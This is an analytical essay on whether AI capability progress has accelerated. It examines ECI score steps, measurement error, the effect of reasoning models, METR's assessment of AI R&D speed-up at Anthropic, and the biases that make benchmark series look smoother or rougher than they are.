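### How measurement error creates jumps

The observed step between two frontier models is the true step plus the error in the newer model's score, minus the error in the older one's. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true step, the variances add:

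$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{observed step}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{true step}) + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. To estimate how uneven progress really was, an analyst measures how much the observed steps vary around the trend and subtracts the part due to error. The scores of AI models tested on the same benchmarks often have errors in the same direction. If those errors have correlation ρ, the part to subtract shrinks by 2ρσ₁σ₂.

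Suppose every release adds exactly 2 points and each score has a standard error of 1.4. The observed steps then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the largest of twelve will on average be about 5 points. The release with that step will appear to have gained two and a half times as much as it did.

Errors in the scores also tend to make large and small steps alternate, because when a score is too high, the step up to it looks too large and the next step looks too small.

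### One pace or two

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier and found a gain of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The interval measures uncertainty in the slope, calculated on the assumption that progress was linear, but their ability estimates suggest that it wasn't. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, ability rose from 1.60 to 1.81, or 0.17 units a year. By GPT-5 in August 2025 it had risen to 2.65, or 0.74 units a year since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

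Epoch AI now describes two trends. Models without reasoning training gained 6 ECI points a year. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The size of the speed-up depends on where the record starts. In an earlier analysis starting in December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. That is a 1.9-fold speed-up, compared with 2.3-fold in the newer figures. GPT-4 probably accounts for much of the difference. It scores 126 on the index, while the June 2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 113. A record that begins with GPT-4 omits that gain but includes the slow year that followed, so the early pace looks lower.

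The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI put it in April 2024 on the ECI, five months before the first reasoning models. On METR's time horizons, it put the change in October 2024, and the speed-up was only 40%. The method could explain the early date. If two fitted lines have to meet and the data jump in September, the second line must start climbing before September to reach the higher level.

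However, reasoning training can't fully explain the acceleration, because models without it also began improving faster. Their best score rose by 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 11 points a year from June 2024 (130.0) to February 2025 (137.6).

### Epoch's test for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the last two, Epoch fitted the two-parameter formula to results on individual questions.

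Epoch compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next release and repeated the process. A curve that fits noise in past data does badly on this test. Epoch also left out observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

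On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. They showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it sped up at one moment. The finding held across four ways of preparing the data. One interpolated between record scores day by day, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

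A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. AI models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests these conditions differ from those developers have recently trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The three positive results are not fully independent. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train AI models by rewarding correct ones. The analysts also chose to split the data at the arrival of reasoning models already knowing that the pace had changed around then. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is strong for tasks with checkable answers but thin for other tasks.

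### Testing single releases

OpenAI's o1 looks like a jump. It scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024, 96 days after o1-mini scored 136.6. The gain was 6.0 points, compared with the 3.7 predicted by the trend of 14 points a year.

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. A 90% interval is about 3.3 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 1.5 and 0.9. If the errors are independent, the step from o1-mini to o1 has a standard error of √(1.5² + 0.9²), or about 1.8 points. The excess of 2.3 points is only 1.3 times that. The next table repeats the calculation for two releases from 2026.

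| Step | Days | Gain | Trend predicts | Excess | Standard error | Excess ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 2.7 | −0.4 |

The calculation may slightly understate the evidence that o1's step was unusually large. The true step can be smaller than the observed one only if o1-mini was better than its score or o1 was worse than its score. But o1-mini's interval extends only 1.4 points above its score, and 3.7 below. Using only the relevant half of each model's interval raises the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7. However, o1's excess is the largest of the 12 between September 2024 and June 2026, and even perfectly steady progress would produce a largest excess of about 1.6 standard errors on average.

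Taken together, the 12 steps show little or no unevenness beyond what error would produce. Their deviations from the trend have a variance of 2.3, while independent errors of the published size would produce 3.7, leaving no variance to attribute to real unevenness. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would produce a variance of 2.1, and the true steps would typically differ from the trend by about half a point, or less than two weeks of progress. Error would also make the deviations alternate, and in 9 of the 11 pairs of neighbouring steps, one was above the trend and the other below it.

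Twelve steps are too few for a precise estimate, and counting only record scores makes the series look steadier because it rules out negative steps. But even if the scores contained no error, the typical deviation would be 1.5 points, or about 40 days of progress. The frontier moved very evenly between September 2024 and June 2026, at least as measured by the ECI.

### The reasoning models and the GPT-4 plateau

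The best candidate for a real jump came just before that period. In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130.0. At the old pace of 6 points a year, the top score would have reached 131.4 when o1-mini arrived 84 days later, but o1-mini scored 136.6. The difference of about 5 points equals more than ten months of progress at the old pace. Even the bottom of o1-mini's interval, 133.0, is above the predicted score. o1-preview, released on the same day, scored 135.8.

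Comparisons between models from the same company give some evidence that reasoning training raises scores. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released 25 days earlier without reasoning training. Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.0 point higher than the ordinary version, but that comparison provides almost no evidence because the interval for the ordinary version runs from 124 to 137.

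The size of the jump depends on the trend used as a baseline. At the new pace of 14 points a year, o1-mini's expected score is 133.2, and the excess falls to 3.4 points. If the faster pace had already begun in the spring of 2024, it accounts for some of the apparent jump.

A stall of similar size came before it. GPT-4 had a record run at the top of the index, according to the July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, 352 days after GPT-4's release, with a score only 0.3 points higher. At a pace of 6 points a year, the frontier would have risen 5.8 points, so it fell 5.5 points short, or about 1.6 standard errors. GPT-4's score may also have been too high, which would make the stall look longer than it was. The June 2023 version scored 4.3 points lower than the original from March.

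### Claude Fable 5.2 and the pace in 2026

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the record of 169 that GPT-6 Astra had set about two months earlier. The trend predicts a gain of 2.3 points in two months, so the 5-point gain was 2.7 points more than expected. If both scores are about as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's was, the gain has a standard error of 2.8 points, and this release alone is weak evidence of a jump above the trend.

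The score of 174 stands out more against the longer trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that it is higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A line through the records up to June 2026 reaches about 168 in November, which is about 6 points below the actual score, or five months of progress.

Part of that gap may come from changes in the index. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November as new results arrived and Epoch refitted the scale. If the same changes raised Claude Fable 5.2 by three points, they account for half the gap. The comparison Barry describes, which uses plausible values drawn for both AI models together, would remove the need to guess at shared errors. It still could not distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend so soon after the release.

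Whether the frontier sped up in late 2025 depends heavily on the choice of starting date. The table shows the pace after a chosen release divided by the pace from o1-mini to that release, using only the scores at the start and end of each period.

| Last release included | Change dated from GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change dated from GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
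| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Moving the start date by two months changes the acceleration from zero to 40%, because GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 and so was below the trend. The second row is higher partly because its last score comes from a newer fit than the others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published documents. Few scores link the AECI's data to Epoch's public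 data, so the AECI and ECI are not directly comparable.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on other evidence, METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR was unsure how far the result applies to messier work.

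The estimate falls to 1.4 when AI models from all developers are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

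Epoch's public scores suggest a further explanation: Anthropic fell behind and then caught up. Claude 3 Opus led the index in February 2024, but by September 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3 points behind GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 retook the lead in June 2026. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year in the first period and 22.4 in the second, so its growth sped up by a factor of 1.7. Growth at the overall frontier sped up by a factor of only 1.2, from 14.8 points a year to 18.0. Catching up is real progress for Anthropic, but it doesn't advance the frontier. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised METR's estimate.

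A single large release can also look like a change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which rose well above the straight line that Anthropic's earlier models had followed. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace increased from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Another starting point gives a ratio of 4.28. With so few releases after the break, the ratio depends mostly on how close the analyst places the break to the big release.

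Later models make the single-jump explanation less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a single step. Later models are the right kind of evidence because they would keep moving further above the old trend only if the change of pace were lasting.

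Outsiders can't check all of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The published scores support some acceleration at Anthropic, but a reader who puts it at 2 instead of 1.4 has to rely on METR's judgement.

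METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Staff at Anthropic disagreed about AI's role. Some respondents to informal polls estimated the speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR gave these estimates little weight.

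### What can make a latent series too smooth

An index averages over benchmarks, so it dilutes a leap in one skill. If mathematical ability rose by 15 points and mathematics had a fifth of the weight, the index would rise by 3 points, about the same as the error in a single step today. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives the top scores on Epoch's. If so, a leap in coding agents would show up more clearly on Anthropic's index.

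Tracking the best score across all developers smooths the record further. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. That gain would take four months at the trend's pace. The frontier rose by 0.8 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored nearly as high as Fable 5. The frontier is a good guide to what the best available AI can do, but it can hide large gains between one company's successive models, which matter to anyone who tests that company's models for safety.

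Regularization can also make a jump in capability look smaller. Ho and colleagues penalize large parameter values, and this penalty most affects the estimates for AI models with few scores, which new frontier models often are. A model that is far ahead may therefore be estimated as closer to the rest until more results arrive. This is less of a concern for the current ECI, because Epoch's Bayesian version uses very wide, flat priors on capability.

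### What can make it too rough

Using too few benchmarks makes progress look more uneven than it is. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic estimated Claude Opus 4.8's position from 11 evaluations, after using 25 for earlier launches. If each evaluation is equally informative, the smaller set increases the error by about half. The values for earlier models also shifted slightly, so part of any new jump in the series comes from the change in evaluations.

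Measurement error grows as AI models approach the top of available benchmarks. Epoch's standard error was about 0.9 points for o1 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. Kinniment and colleagues also report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An analyst who ignored the growing error could conclude that progress was becoming more erratic.

Choosing record scores introduces another distortion, because the AI model with the highest estimate is often one whose error happened to be positive. If five equally capable models each have a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of their scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. If the number of competing models stays the same, this bias affects the level of the frontier but hardly affects its slope. If that number rises from two to ten, the bias grows by about 1.5 points, which looks like five extra weeks of progress.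 The frontier is crowded. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166.

Irregular release dates also make the steps between models hard to compare. Steady growth of 14 points a year gives a step of 0.6 points after 16 days and 4.0 after 104 days, so an analyst has to divide each step by the time between releases. But dividing by a short time magnifies the error. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and came out 16 days later, which is a pace of 55 points a year with a standard error of 39.

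### The same months on single benchmarks

Progress over the same period looks much more uneven on single benchmarks. The next table converts the frontier's ECI scores at five dates into expected scores on ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML, using the difficulties and slopes in Epoch's index.

| Frontier model | Date | ECI | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 14% | 33% |
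| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 88% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 97% | 80% |

Across the four intervals, the ECI rose by 23, 11, 15 and 15 points a year, while the expected ARC-AGI score rose by 85, 57, 46 and 18 percentage points a year. Judged by ARC-AGI alone, progress slowed to about a fifth of its initial pace, even though the ECI rose as fast in the last interval as in the one before. WeirdML has a shallower curve, and its expected score rose by 23 to 27 points a year after the first interval.

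FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, gave the opposite impression. Near the bottom of its scale, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 8% with an ECI of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini, released on the same day, at 19% with an ECI of 142.0. The score more than doubles, although the 3.2-point ECI gap corresponds to less than three months of frontier progress.

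The best FrontierMath score rose from 25% in August 2025 to 40% by the end of the year and 94% by September 2026. Its rate of increase roughly doubled, from about 37 to 79 percentage points a year, though Epoch's corrections to faulty problems added to the later rise. Over the same two periods, the ECI frontier sped up from about 13 points a year to 16 based on GPT-6 Astra's original score of 166, or to 20 based on its later score of 169.
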